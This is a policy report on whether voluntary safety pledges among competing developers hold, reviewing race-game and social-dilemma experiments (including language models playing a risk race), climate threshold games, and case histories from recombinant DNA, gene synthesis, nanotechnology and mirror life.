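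The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out the player's first move, p rises to 0.11. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players are instead more likely to choose it again when they are ahead, possibly because Unsafe moves put people ahead, so the leaders include many who prefer Unsafe anyway.

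People who started with Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later. Their odds of choosing it were about a quarter higher in the fullest regression, but this difference is also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

These findings are good reasons to run another experiment, and the one about copying a rival is the most likely to hold up. They can't show what caused the Unsafe moves, because the researchers didn't control what rivals did, and each player's choices affected the other's. A better test would pair participants with a computer that follows a script, and would specify the comparison in advance. The paper also recommends reducing competitive pressure, but every participant faced the same kind of competition, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved with less of it. (The Future of Life Institute funded Han's work on the study.)

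The results suggest that observability alone does not ensure safe play, since Unsafe play was common even though each player could see everything the other did. If people copy what they see, showing developers each other's conduct may spread whichever behavior is already more common, caution or racing.

### The same game played by language models

For *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for people and for five of the models. The figures for people leave out the first round, and each model's figure comes from only ten races.

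| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Over the first five rounds, two larger models from Anthropic were more cautious on average than people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time. Opus nearly always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its average doesn't reflect its behavior at either level.

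The models also varied much less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of play into eleven common patterns, plus some that fitted none. People produced all eleven, whereas every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same average as people but didn't respond to its rival's last move as they did, so a matching average is poor evidence that a model plays like a person.

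Instructions had a much larger effect on the models than risk preferences had on people. Pham and colleagues found that each model played Unsafe more often when told that its company's executive liked risk than when told that the executive avoided it. The increase ranged from 51 to 98 percentage points across models.

It's also unclear how well the models understood the game, because the researchers ran their main comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move. Researchers can't simply have language models play the developers to find out how people would respond to a new guideline.

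### Talking before choosing

People cooperate more in prisoner's dilemma experiments when they can talk to each other, although in theory promises make no difference. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of these experiments and found that predictions based on pure self-interest usually failed, most clearly on the effect of talking. On average, the chance to meet and talk raised the rate of cooperation by about 40 percentage points.

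Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effect sizes from this literature. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For communication, *d* was 1.01. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84% of those who could not.

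Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46). This favours a forum whose members meet over one that collects comments by email, although the comparison is partly between different experiments that may have differed in other ways. The effect of communication was also stronger in larger groups, which is encouraging for forums with many members.

Balliet found no statistically significant difference between talking before a repeated game and talking during it. This is weak evidence against the timing condition, that an early forum is better than a late one, because people in a laboratory don't build factories or promise investors a release date between rounds. The result does suggest that developers should keep meeting after they have signed.

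Talk may increase cooperation for two reasons, which have different implications for companies. It may convince people that others will cooperate, which would also help companies if they are in a coordination game. Or people may keep promises, even when they would gain by breaking them, because they would otherwise feel guilty. That explains cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma, but it is less likely to carry over to a company, because the person who makes the promise at a forum may not be the one who decides two years later whether to release a product.

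### Paying to punish

A forum may need something stronger than talk if members start to cheat. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999, journal version 2000), Fehr and Gächter studied whether people would enforce cooperation themselves. Students played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens per round to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every group member, so contributing a token cost its owner 0.6 and earned the other three 1.2 in total. In one version, members could then see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce one another's earnings.

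The participants punished heavily, although someone who cared only about money would never pay to punish, at least in the last round. The further a member fell below what the group usually contributed, the more the others punished them. The threat of punishment raised average contributions from about a fifth of the tokens to nearly three fifths when groups changed every round, and from less than two fifths to about 85% when the same four people stayed together.

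Later experiments had similar results. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange's *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* combined 187 effect sizes from experiments on rewards and penalties. Penalties increased cooperation (*d* = 0.70), and the effect was stronger in groups that stayed together. This somewhat supports the view that rivals who will meet again can discipline one another.

In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (2013), Balliet and Van Lange analysed 83 studies with 7,361 participants and found that punishment worked better in societies where people trusted each other more. If the pattern also holds among companies, a penalty clause won't fully make up for distrust between rivals, and meetings that build trust may make penalties more effective.

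Fehr and Gächter's players could see who had contributed too little, and each group developed its own sense of a normal contribution. A written guideline can supply such a standard in advance, so that members argue less about what counts as a breach. It is less clear who would punish a breach. A student in the experiment may spend money on punishing a free rider out of anger, but a company has to justify the expense to its owners. It may prefer to let a rival do the punishing, which is another form of free riding. Penalties from a regulator or a major customer avoid this problem.

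### Pledges when nobody knows where the danger begins

Shared danger seemed to be a weak restraint in Tan's model. Climate change experiments suggest it can be a strong one, but only when people know roughly how much restraint is enough.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Group members proposed a joint target and made non-binding pledges, then decided how much to contribute. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. Some groups knew the exact threshold, and others knew only its range.

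In a simplified example, ten players can each give up to 15 units at a cost of 1 per unit, and each player loses 20 if the total falls short of a threshold. If the players know the threshold is 100, they can reach it by giving 10 each. Anyone who then gives less saves at most 10 and loses 20, so nobody wants to cheat. This is a coordination game, so a pledge can help.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. Within that range, each additional unit reduces the risk of disaster by one percentage point. The giver gives up 1 for a benefit worth 0.2 to them and 2 to the group as a whole. Uncertainty has therefore turned the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if each gave 15, but each player does better by giving nothing.

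The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. Groups that knew the threshold usually cooperated well enough to avoid the disaster, while cooperation collapsed in groups that didn't know it. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be had no such effect. People largely did what they had proposed and pledged when they knew the threshold, but when they didn't know it, they pledged less than they had proposed and then contributed less than they had pledged.

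Partly reducing the uncertainty can be enough to restore cooperation. In the example, if the threshold lies between 95 and 105, each unit contributed within that range reduces the risk by ten percentage points and is worth 2 to the giver, so full cooperation is stable again. The dividing line between stable and unstable cooperation is a range 20 units wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. In related experiments, groups did worst when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. They coped better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

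A forum on a new technology might therefore achieve more by having scientists narrow down where the danger begins than by persuading companies that a disaster would be terrible. The forum can't pick a convenient number, because companies have to believe that the danger really starts there. *Climate negotiations relying on "dangerous" thresholds will not succeed*, an article from the research network Environment for Development (EfD), makes a similar point about climate negotiators, who wanted science to set their threshold because a political one would not be credible. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, since scientists may be unable to give a narrow range early in a technology's life.

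### Pledges under review

If people fall short of their pledges, an obvious response is to compare pledges and results in public. The Paris Agreement on climate change relies on this method. Each country sets its own pledge and is not fined for falling short. A review then shows whether similar countries have made similar pledges, whether the pledges add up to the global goal, and whether countries keep them.

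*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) compared groups with and without a review process. Review led groups to set higher targets and members to pledge more, but it had little effect on how much they contributed.

This result is a warning for any forum that relies mainly on a public list of commitments. When participants could only observe one another, they had a reason to look generous when they pledged, but not enough reason to pay later. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, people could also respond to what they saw by reducing a free rider's earnings. The two games differ in too many other ways for an exact comparison, but together they suggest that review needs to carry consequences. Outside the laboratory, customers, employees or legislators may read a bad review and act on it, so public review could work better for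 companies than it did for these participants.

### From players to companies

The small payments in these experiments are a weakness. A participant who loses misses out on a £2 prize, whereas a developer that falls behind may lose its business. Larger sums don't necessarily make people more selfish, since Sally found that the effect of monetary stakes was often the opposite of what self-interest would predict. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect at high stakes, and could either overstate or understate it.

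Students and online participants also differ from executives, but testing executives would solve only part of the problem, because a company decides through managers, lawyers and a board. Its staff may lose their jobs if they are too cautious. In the race experiment, winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The losers still collected their £2, but a careful company that keeps losing may run out of money and leave the industry to less careful ones.

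The race game also leaves out much of the danger of AI, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. It therefore can't test whether shared danger makes developers more careful. The threshold games do include shared danger, but their players don't compete with a rival for a prize. No player in these experiments faces both shared danger and competition, as a frontier AI developer might.

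Retaliation is also easy with only two players, because only one other player could have cheated. If five developers compete and one cheats, a developer that speeds up in response also harms the three that kept their word. A two-player game can't test coverage either, since there is no third company outside the agreement. Pham and colleagues ran races with three to five players, using two of the language models, and found no steady change in Unsafe play as the number of rivals grew. But the players were not people, and the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

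Experiments are better at testing claims about how people respond to a rule. Their results contradict the claim that unenforced promises are always worthless, and cast doubt on whether raising a private risk reliably makes people careful. Experiments also let a forum's organisers try out a reporting rule or a penalty cheaply before asking companies to accept it. An obvious next experiment would add a pledge to the race game. Some groups would face a penalty for breaking the pledge, and others would include a third player who refuses to sign it.

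## Case histories from biotechnology and nanotechnology

Case histories show how people decide whether to keep a promise when their patents, careers or companies may be at stake. But nobody varied the rules one at a time, as an experimenter would, so the histories are better at showing how people came to follow a guideline than at showing which of its features mattered. This section covers recombinant DNA, gene synthesis, nanotechnology and mirror life. Recombinant DNA is by far the best documented, because the participants left large archives and a federal court later examined one of the breaches in detail.

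### A pause that held

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. Researchers first copied such DNA in bacteria in 1973. That June, scientists at a small research meeting voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already dropped one of his own experiments after a colleague phoned and urged him not to do it.

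In July 1974, Berg's committee published a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of this research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines. They admitted that they had little evidence of actual danger and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

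The moratorium lasted about seven months. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan reports knowing of no violations, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so a violation could have gone undetected. But academic scientists compete by publishing, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had to hide the results or explain the violation.

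The pause also covered an unusually large share of the scientists who could do this work. Few laboratories were capable of it, and the eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had just pioneered gene splicing in bacteria. The scientists most likely to get results first had publicly agreed to wait, and they had to wait only until the meeting.

### Who wrote the Asilomar statement

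The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The academy sponsored it, with money from the National Cancer Institute (part of NIH) and the National Science Foundation. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the organisers invited people who were doing or considering such experiments, experts who could help assess the hazards, and people chosen by the session chairmen. They did not seek official representatives of governments or scientific agencies. Of the 155 participants, 134 came from research, governmental and industrial institutions and 21 from the press. The reporters had agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended.

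At the end of the third day, the organisers drafted a provisional statement. The participants debated it section by section on the last day and voted on amendments by a show of hands. After the meeting, the organisers redrafted the text using the votes and some later written comments. The scientists shaped the statement together, although five of them wrote the text. Hardly anyone there represented a government or a company, so Asilomar was closer to a profession regulating itself than to a multi-stakeholder forum.

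The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) allowed most experiments to resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. It set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, scientists had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. At the highest, they had to work behind air locks and shower before leaving. Riskier experiments also required biological containment, meaning bacteria and carrier DNA unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The statement still ruled out a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and those with more than ten litres of culture that could make a harmful product.

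This was much more usable than a list of principles, because scientists could look up an experiment and find out roughly which precautions it needed. The participants also agreed to share safer bacteria and carrier DNA freely, so a laboratory could comply without developing its own. In terms of the payoff table, this raised the payoff from restraint.

One section of the draft, apparently about monitoring compliance, was never discussed. The organisers left it out of the final statement, partly because it suited mainly American institutions, and attached a possible monitoring scheme to their own report instead.

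### The power of grants

An NIH advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded research on the day the conference ended. Permanent guidelines took another sixteen months. Fredrickson, the former NIH director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists" by then. He gives this as one reason for issuing the guidelines in June 1976 without waiting for an environmental impact statement, a decision that critics later challenged in court. He therefore had a motive to stress the urgency, but his account is still the best evidence of how long the promises might have lasted without formal backing.

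NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they funded. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone who took its money, as *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* explains (Johnson, 1982).

The clearest example of a penalty is the case of Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without permission from his university or NIH. NIH withheld $162,283 from his grant for research on mouse cells and attached conditions to his other grants. Cline argued that this was too harsh, but the health department's appeals board upheld the penalty (DAB 1982). He had paid for the experiments partly with non-federal money, but the guidelines still applied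 because by then they covered all recombinant DNA research sponsored by any institution that received NIH support for such work, so universities that wanted federal grants had to make sure their other projects complied too.

Cline also resigned as head of his department, and Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to his reputation was the main punishment. But Cline had also broken the rules on human subjects, which was the more serious offence, so the penalty doesn't show how NIH would have treated someone who had broken only the DNA guidelines.

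### The insulin gene

A better test of the guidelines came in 1977 at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where researchers were trying to be the first to clone the insulin gene. One of them, Axel Ullrich, used a new piece of carrier DNA called pBR322. The NIH committee had provisionally approved it in January, but the NIH director had not yet certified it, and the guidelines required both. Cook-Deegan thinks that Ullrich did not understand the difference at first. A UCSF colleague made the same mistake with the growth hormone gene.

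According to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that pBR322 was not certified. On 2 March he confirmed that he had cloned the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene to be cloned. After his laboratory chief talked to a senior NIH official, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then cloned the gene again with different carrier DNA, which NIH certified on 18 April. The laboratory's directors announced the success in May without mentioning the first attempt.

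It is hard to think of any reason other than the guidelines for a scientist in a race to destroy the clone that had just won it, so this is unusually good evidence that the guidelines changed behavior. They delayed the laboratory by perhaps two months but did not make the work safer. Cook-Deegan describes the second carrier as technically inferior to and less safe than the first, pBR322, which NIH certified that July.

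The case is less encouraging about whether breaches can be detected. The guidelines depended on people reporting themselves, and this breach happened at one of the best-known laboratories in the field. A reporter for *Science* revealed it in September, more than six months later. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action. Many years later, a judge in a patent case relied on facts that neither investigation had uncovered.

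NIH could also penalize a scientist who was following the safety rules. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who had helped write the guidelines, often said the dangers were imaginary. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, requested his records under the Freedom of Information Act and found that a required agreement was missing from NIH's files. NIH suspended his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months, although investigations found nothing wrong with his laboratory practices.

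### Companies without grants

Companies that took no federal money had no legal duty to follow the guidelines. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies told the health secretary that only a new law could extend the guidelines to all research in the country. Fredrickson counts twelve bills in the Congress then in session. Two got through full committees, but none reached a floor vote in either chamber. Scientists had lobbied hard against the bills, partly because some included heavy penalties.

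Johnson reports that most industries nevertheless chose to comply, and Cook-Deegan says the same of privately funded researchers. Many companies also submitted their projects to NIH for approval. But neither gives a count or cites an audit, so the rate of compliance is unknown, and so is how much the guidelines changed companies' behavior.

Companies probably complied for several reasons. Congress could have revived the bills after an accident or a scandal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already stopped the research for a while, and companies didn't want a different law in every city. The government also told regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use the powers they already had. Officials considered a reward as well. According to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, the government could process patent applications faster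 for companies that certified that they followed the guidelines in whole or in part.

Trade secrets were a problem because NIH had limited power to protect the confidential information companies sent it. The ten-litre limit mattered little to university laboratories, but it was a serious obstacle for companies that wanted to make drugs in bulk, and by 1980 firms were pressing hard for exemptions.

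The race to make human insulin shows how competitors could follow the rules and still look for an advantage. The National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) notes that many writers describe a race between Harvard, UCSF and Genentech, a start-up that Boyer had co-founded. The journalist Stephen Hall recounts in *Invisible Frontiers* that the Harvard group took its human DNA to a high-security laboratory in England because of the rules. Genentech, which won the race, built its insulin gene from chemicals, so the strictest rules did not apply. This was a legitimate way to avoid the suspected hazard.

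### Rules that got easier to follow

Within six months of issuing the guidelines, Fredrickson thought they needed revising. But NIH had included no procedure for this, so the rules barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced. He also regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who could have told them that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic.

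The revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, let anyone propose a change, which the committee then had to publish and discuss in public. Over the next few years, the committee repeatedly relaxed the rules. By July 1981 it had exempted most work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80% of studies. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, was by then proposing to make the guidelines voluntary and drop the penalties. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

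This is close to Collingridge's recommendation to make decisions that people can reverse as they learn more. It probably also helped compliance. Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have broken the rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. The evidence on compliance therefore comes mostly from people who could expect the burden to shrink. Scientists and companies might have behaved very differently if the danger had turned out to be worse than expected and the rules had become stricter each year, just as companies were investing in products.

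### Was Asilomar too narrow?

Some critics object to how Asilomar's organisers chose the questions to discuss. GMWatch (2025), a website that campaigns against genetic modification, quotes the historian of science Charles Weiner, who observed that the organisers excluded human genetic engineering and possible abuses of the research. The meeting was about the safety of the tools, or "the means, not the ends". Inf'OGM (2025), a French information service critical of genetically modified crops, reports that the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer made much the same complaint in 1975.

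*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) summarises the academic version of this criticism. Benjamin Hurlbut argues that the public should help decide what a technology is for, and that the people who stand to profit from it should not decide alone. At Asilomar, scientists defined the problem as laboratory safety, solved it, and left everyone else to react. Sheila Jasanoff and Hurlbut have called for new global institutions to bring in a wider range of views. Berg defended the meeting, crediting its success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. Scientists also tend to count avoiding strict legislation as a success, though critics may see it as the problem.

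Berg is probably right that a broader agenda would have made agreement harder. The participants took four days to agree on laboratory precautions and would not have settled the ethics of altering human beings in the same week. But the ethical questions arose anyway only five years later, when Cline put recombinant DNA into patients. Cook-Deegan notes that guidelines meant to prevent biohazards were poorly suited to clinical experiments. Fredrickson's regret about infection experts also suggests that the range of people invited was too narrow even for the technical work.

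The public also soon got involved. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing before he issued the guidelines, although many scientists resented it. Protesters disrupted a meeting at the academy in 1977. At the end of 1978, the advisory committee gained fourteen new members, six of whom were not biologists. So the criticism applies better to the conference than to the system that grew out of it, which became more open largely because of pressure from outsiders.

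Scientists have since held several meetings modelled on Asilomar, and a set of AI principles was named after it in 2017. Participants at a follow-up workshop in 2000, including many of the original organisers, concluded that the 1975 format would no longer work because opinion about biotechnology had become polarised and too many scientists had commercial interests.

About 300 people attended a fiftieth-anniversary summit at Asilomar in February 2025 (Kong, *On Trust*, 2025). Groups wrote separate statements, called "entreaties", and did not try to agree on a single text. Each entreaty needed at least 30 participants as named authors or endorsers (Rice Magazine, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*), and 27 were published (Rice University, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*). Because an entreaty needed support from only about a tenth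 of the participants, the collection is a record of opinions and not a joint conclusion. No funder or regulator had promised to act on it. Even so, GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that campaigners and academics challenged the summit's democratic legitimacy while it was still going on.

### Gene synthesis and the cheaper standard

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send in, then mail it to them. Somebody could use this service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus, so careful companies check who the customer is and compare each order with the DNA of known pathogens. Screening takes staff time and delays orders without benefiting the customer, so a company that skips it can be faster and cheaper.

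In 2009 two screening standards competed for the industry's support. Stephen Maurer, a science-policy scholar at Berkeley, has written several accounts of the contest, but he was not neutral, because he had worked with the companies behind the stricter standard. Their largely German trade association had begun work in 2008 on a code under which a human expert would examine any order that resembled part of a pathogen. Two of the largest firms, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a cheaper method in which a computer would compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences.

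The trade association adopted its code that November. GeneArt and DNA2.0 dropped their cheaper proposal and, with three other large companies, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol, like the association's code, required human review. Maurer attributes much of this to criticism in the scientific press and to companies' fear of looking careless to their customers. If he is right, competition raised the standard, which the simple race model does not predict. The stakes were fairly low, though, because few orders resemble a pathogen and the extra work was affordable.

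Companies wrote both codes, so the process was self-regulation. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and Maurer complained that it recommended less than the leading companies were already doing. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, but a terrorist needs only one supplier that doesn't check orders.

A supplier can also sign the protocol and still fail to catch a dangerous order. In a test reported in 2024, a team led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA. The industry replied that the order came from a genuine biosecurity organisation, so a supplier that checked the customer could reasonably have approved it. Even so, outsiders can't learn much about how well suppliers screen orders without placing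 test orders, which few people do.

Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that would require researchers with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. Like the 1976 guidelines, it relied on federal funding for its force, but it applied that force to companies through their customers. In May 2025, before the framework had been properly tested, an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance, from October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in early 2026 would create one in the United States. More than sixteen years after the industry wrote its codes, companies in most of the world could still ignore them.

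### Nanotechnology and the empty forms

Nanotechnology companies make materials with structures a few billionths of a metre across. At that size, a familiar substance can behave differently in the body or the environment. By the mid-2000s such materials were already in products, and regulators knew little about which companies were making what.

In 2007 the chemical company DuPont and Environmental Defense, as the campaign group from the Thomas affair was then called, published the Nano Risk Framework. It takes a company through six steps, from describing a material and its life cycle to deciding what to do about the risks and reviewing that decision later. DuPont tried it on several materials and published the results, but its competitors were not obliged to use it. Only DuPont and Environmental Defense had written the framework, and a coalition that included trade unions and Friends of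 the Earth had rejected the draft as "fundamentally flawed", fearing that a voluntary scheme would delay regulation.

Two government schemes show how companies responded when reporting on nanomaterials was voluntary. Britain's environment department ran one for two years from September 2006 and received 13 submissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a larger one in January 2008. By December, 29 companies and associations had sent in information on 123 materials, but only four companies had agreed to join a more demanding programme that could involve new safety tests. The EPA estimated that companies had reported only about a tenth of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market.

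Some of the other companies may not have known that the scheme applied to them, or may have had nothing useful to report, so their silence does not show that they were hiding hazards. But filling in the forms took time, might reveal trade secrets and gave the EPA information it could use to regulate the company, while a competitor that stayed silent lost nothing.

France made annual reporting compulsory from 2013 and received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the French rules used a different definition and also covered distributors, so several companies could report the same material. But definitions seem unlikely to explain most of the difference between 13 and 3,000. The EPA also stopped relying on voluntary reporting and required a one-off report in 2017.

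### Mirror life, before anyone can build it

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA. A mirror bacterium would be a whole living cell built from the reversed molecules. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria recognise their targets by shape, so they might not stop it.

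In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and might be impossible to contain. They recommended that scientists not create mirror bacteria and that funders not pay for the attempt, unless strong new evidence shows it to be safe. They estimated that the technology was at least a decade away. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had stopped her own work towards a mirror cell.

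Rice Magazine's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* lists mirror life among the subjects of the 2025 entreaties. Scientists and policy specialists held larger conferences on mirror life in Paris that June and in Manchester that September. The organisers brought in people from more disciplines than Asilomar had, including immunologists and ecologists, and did so earlier. Companies had little reason to attend, because nobody sells a mirror organism or has promised one to investors.

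Mirror bacteria are the nearest thing to the ideal case for an early forum. They would endanger everyone, including whoever built them, and the proposed rule has a fairly clear boundary, the living cell. In the threshold experiments, people kept their pledges much better when they knew where the danger began. Developers also lose very little at present by giving up mirror bacteria, so they can agree easily, but for the same reason it is impossible to tell how strong the agreement is.

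The difficult cases are likely to arise before anyone builds a complete mirror cell. Mirror-image proteins are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble such proteins inside a cell, could make them cheaply, but building one would be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. A company may have a good commercial reason to build a mirror ribosome while sincerely promising never to build a cell. Scientists disagree about whether a moratorium should cover mirror ribosomes. They would do better to settle this before anyone has invested in a factory.

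### What four chosen cases cannot prove

The table gives a rough judgement of how the five conditions stood in each case.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gene synthesis | Nanotechnology | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Very high in funded research, voluntary for companies | High by capacity, but with suppliers outside | Low | High among the few relevant scientists |
| Observability | Moderate, through publications and local committees | Low without test orders | Low | Not yet tested |
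| Consequence | Loss of grants and reputation | Possible loss of customers | Almost none | Loss of funding and reputation, not yet tested |
| Timing | Before there was an industry | After the industry had formed | After products were on sale | At least a decade ahead |
| Shared danger | Strong belief at first, then weaker | Weak for any one company | Weak for most companies | Very strong |

The recombinant DNA guidelines were tied to grants, and people mostly followed them, whereas the nanotechnology schemes had no penalties, and most companies ignored them. This contrast between the first and third columns doesn't prove that penalties made people comply, because recombinant DNA also did better on the other four conditions, and any of them could have made the difference. The developers also differed in what they stood to lose. A university scientist who followed the guidelines might lose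 a few months and a prize, but would still have a salary.

Comparing 1974 with 1976 helps to separate some of these explanations, because the scientists and the technology stayed much the same while conditions on grants replaced promises. If Fredrickson was right that the promises were weakening, the grant conditions probably explain some of the compliance. Ullrich's destruction of his bacteria is stronger evidence that the rule changed behavior than a high rate of compliance is, since he gave up a valuable result because of it. Neither example shows how much weaker compliance would have been with smaller penalties or more competitors.

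The outcomes are just as hard to interpret. No known epidemic started in a recombinant DNA laboratory, but by 1982 many scientists thought they had exaggerated the risk. If so, there would have been no epidemic without the guidelines either. As far as anyone knows, no one has used a synthetic gene to start an outbreak, which may be because of screening or because few people would try.

The famous cases are also a biased sample. People write about Asilomar, and organisers of later meetings borrow its name, because it produced rules that lasted. A forum that broke up in disagreement after two meetings leaves few records. Nobody knows how many such forums there were, so we could not estimate a new forum's chance of success even from an accurate history of every famous forum.

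## Statistical studies of voluntary industry codes

Four case histories are too few for statistical analysis, but voluntary environmental codes have covered thousands of factories, and US law requires many of those factories to report their pollution. Researchers can therefore compare members of a code with non-members over several years. Most of the codes they have studied had no real penalties, and members usually did no better than non-members, with one exception.

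### The trouble with comparing members and non-members

Suppose an industry has 200 plants. Half belong to tidy firms, which will cut their pollution by 10% this year whatever happens, and half to untidy firms, which will cut it by 2%. A new code attracts 80 of the tidy plants and 20 of the untidy ones, but has no effect on pollution. Members then cut their pollution by 8.4% on average and non-members by 3.6%. The code may seem to have caused this difference of 4.8 percentage points, but it arises because more of the tidy plants joined.

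A code that works can look harmful if mostly untidy firms join because they need a good reputation more. If the code makes every member cut by an extra 2 points, and the members are 80 untidy plants and 20 tidy ones, members cut by 5.6% while non-members cut by 8.4%.

Researchers can't reliably compare members of a code with equally careful non-members, because no database records firms' intentions. They can instead compare each firm with itself before and after it joined (a fixed-effects model). This removes any permanent difference between firms, but the estimated effect of joining is based only on firms that joined or left during the study.

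Another way is to find an instrument, which is something that makes firms more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect their pollution. Membership of the trade association before it had a code might qualify. For example, the code might cover 80% of plants whose owners were already members and 30% of other plants, and the first group might cut its pollution by 1 point more. If earlier membership affects pollution only through the code, the 50-percentage-point difference in coverage caused that 1-point difference, so the code cuts pollution by 2 points at a plant that joins. Nobody can fully test whether earlier membership affects pollution in other ways.

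Many evaluations do not address this problem. In *Environmental Certification and the GEF* (2010), STAP, the scientific advisers to an international environmental fund, warned that project designers typically ignored self-selection. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* found only 37 relevant studies of labels for sustainably made goods. Fourteen used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found a benefit.

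### Responsible Care

Researchers have studied Responsible Care more closely than any other voluntary industry code. The American chemical industry's trade association adopted it at the end of the 1980s, after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Nash, who has compared such codes across industries, finds that trade associations impose them where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted. No outside group shared the authority to write Responsible Care, so it was self-regulation rather than the work of a multi-stakeholder forum.

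Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which listed more than 100 management practices. It required companies to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but set no target for how much waste to cut. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never had, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

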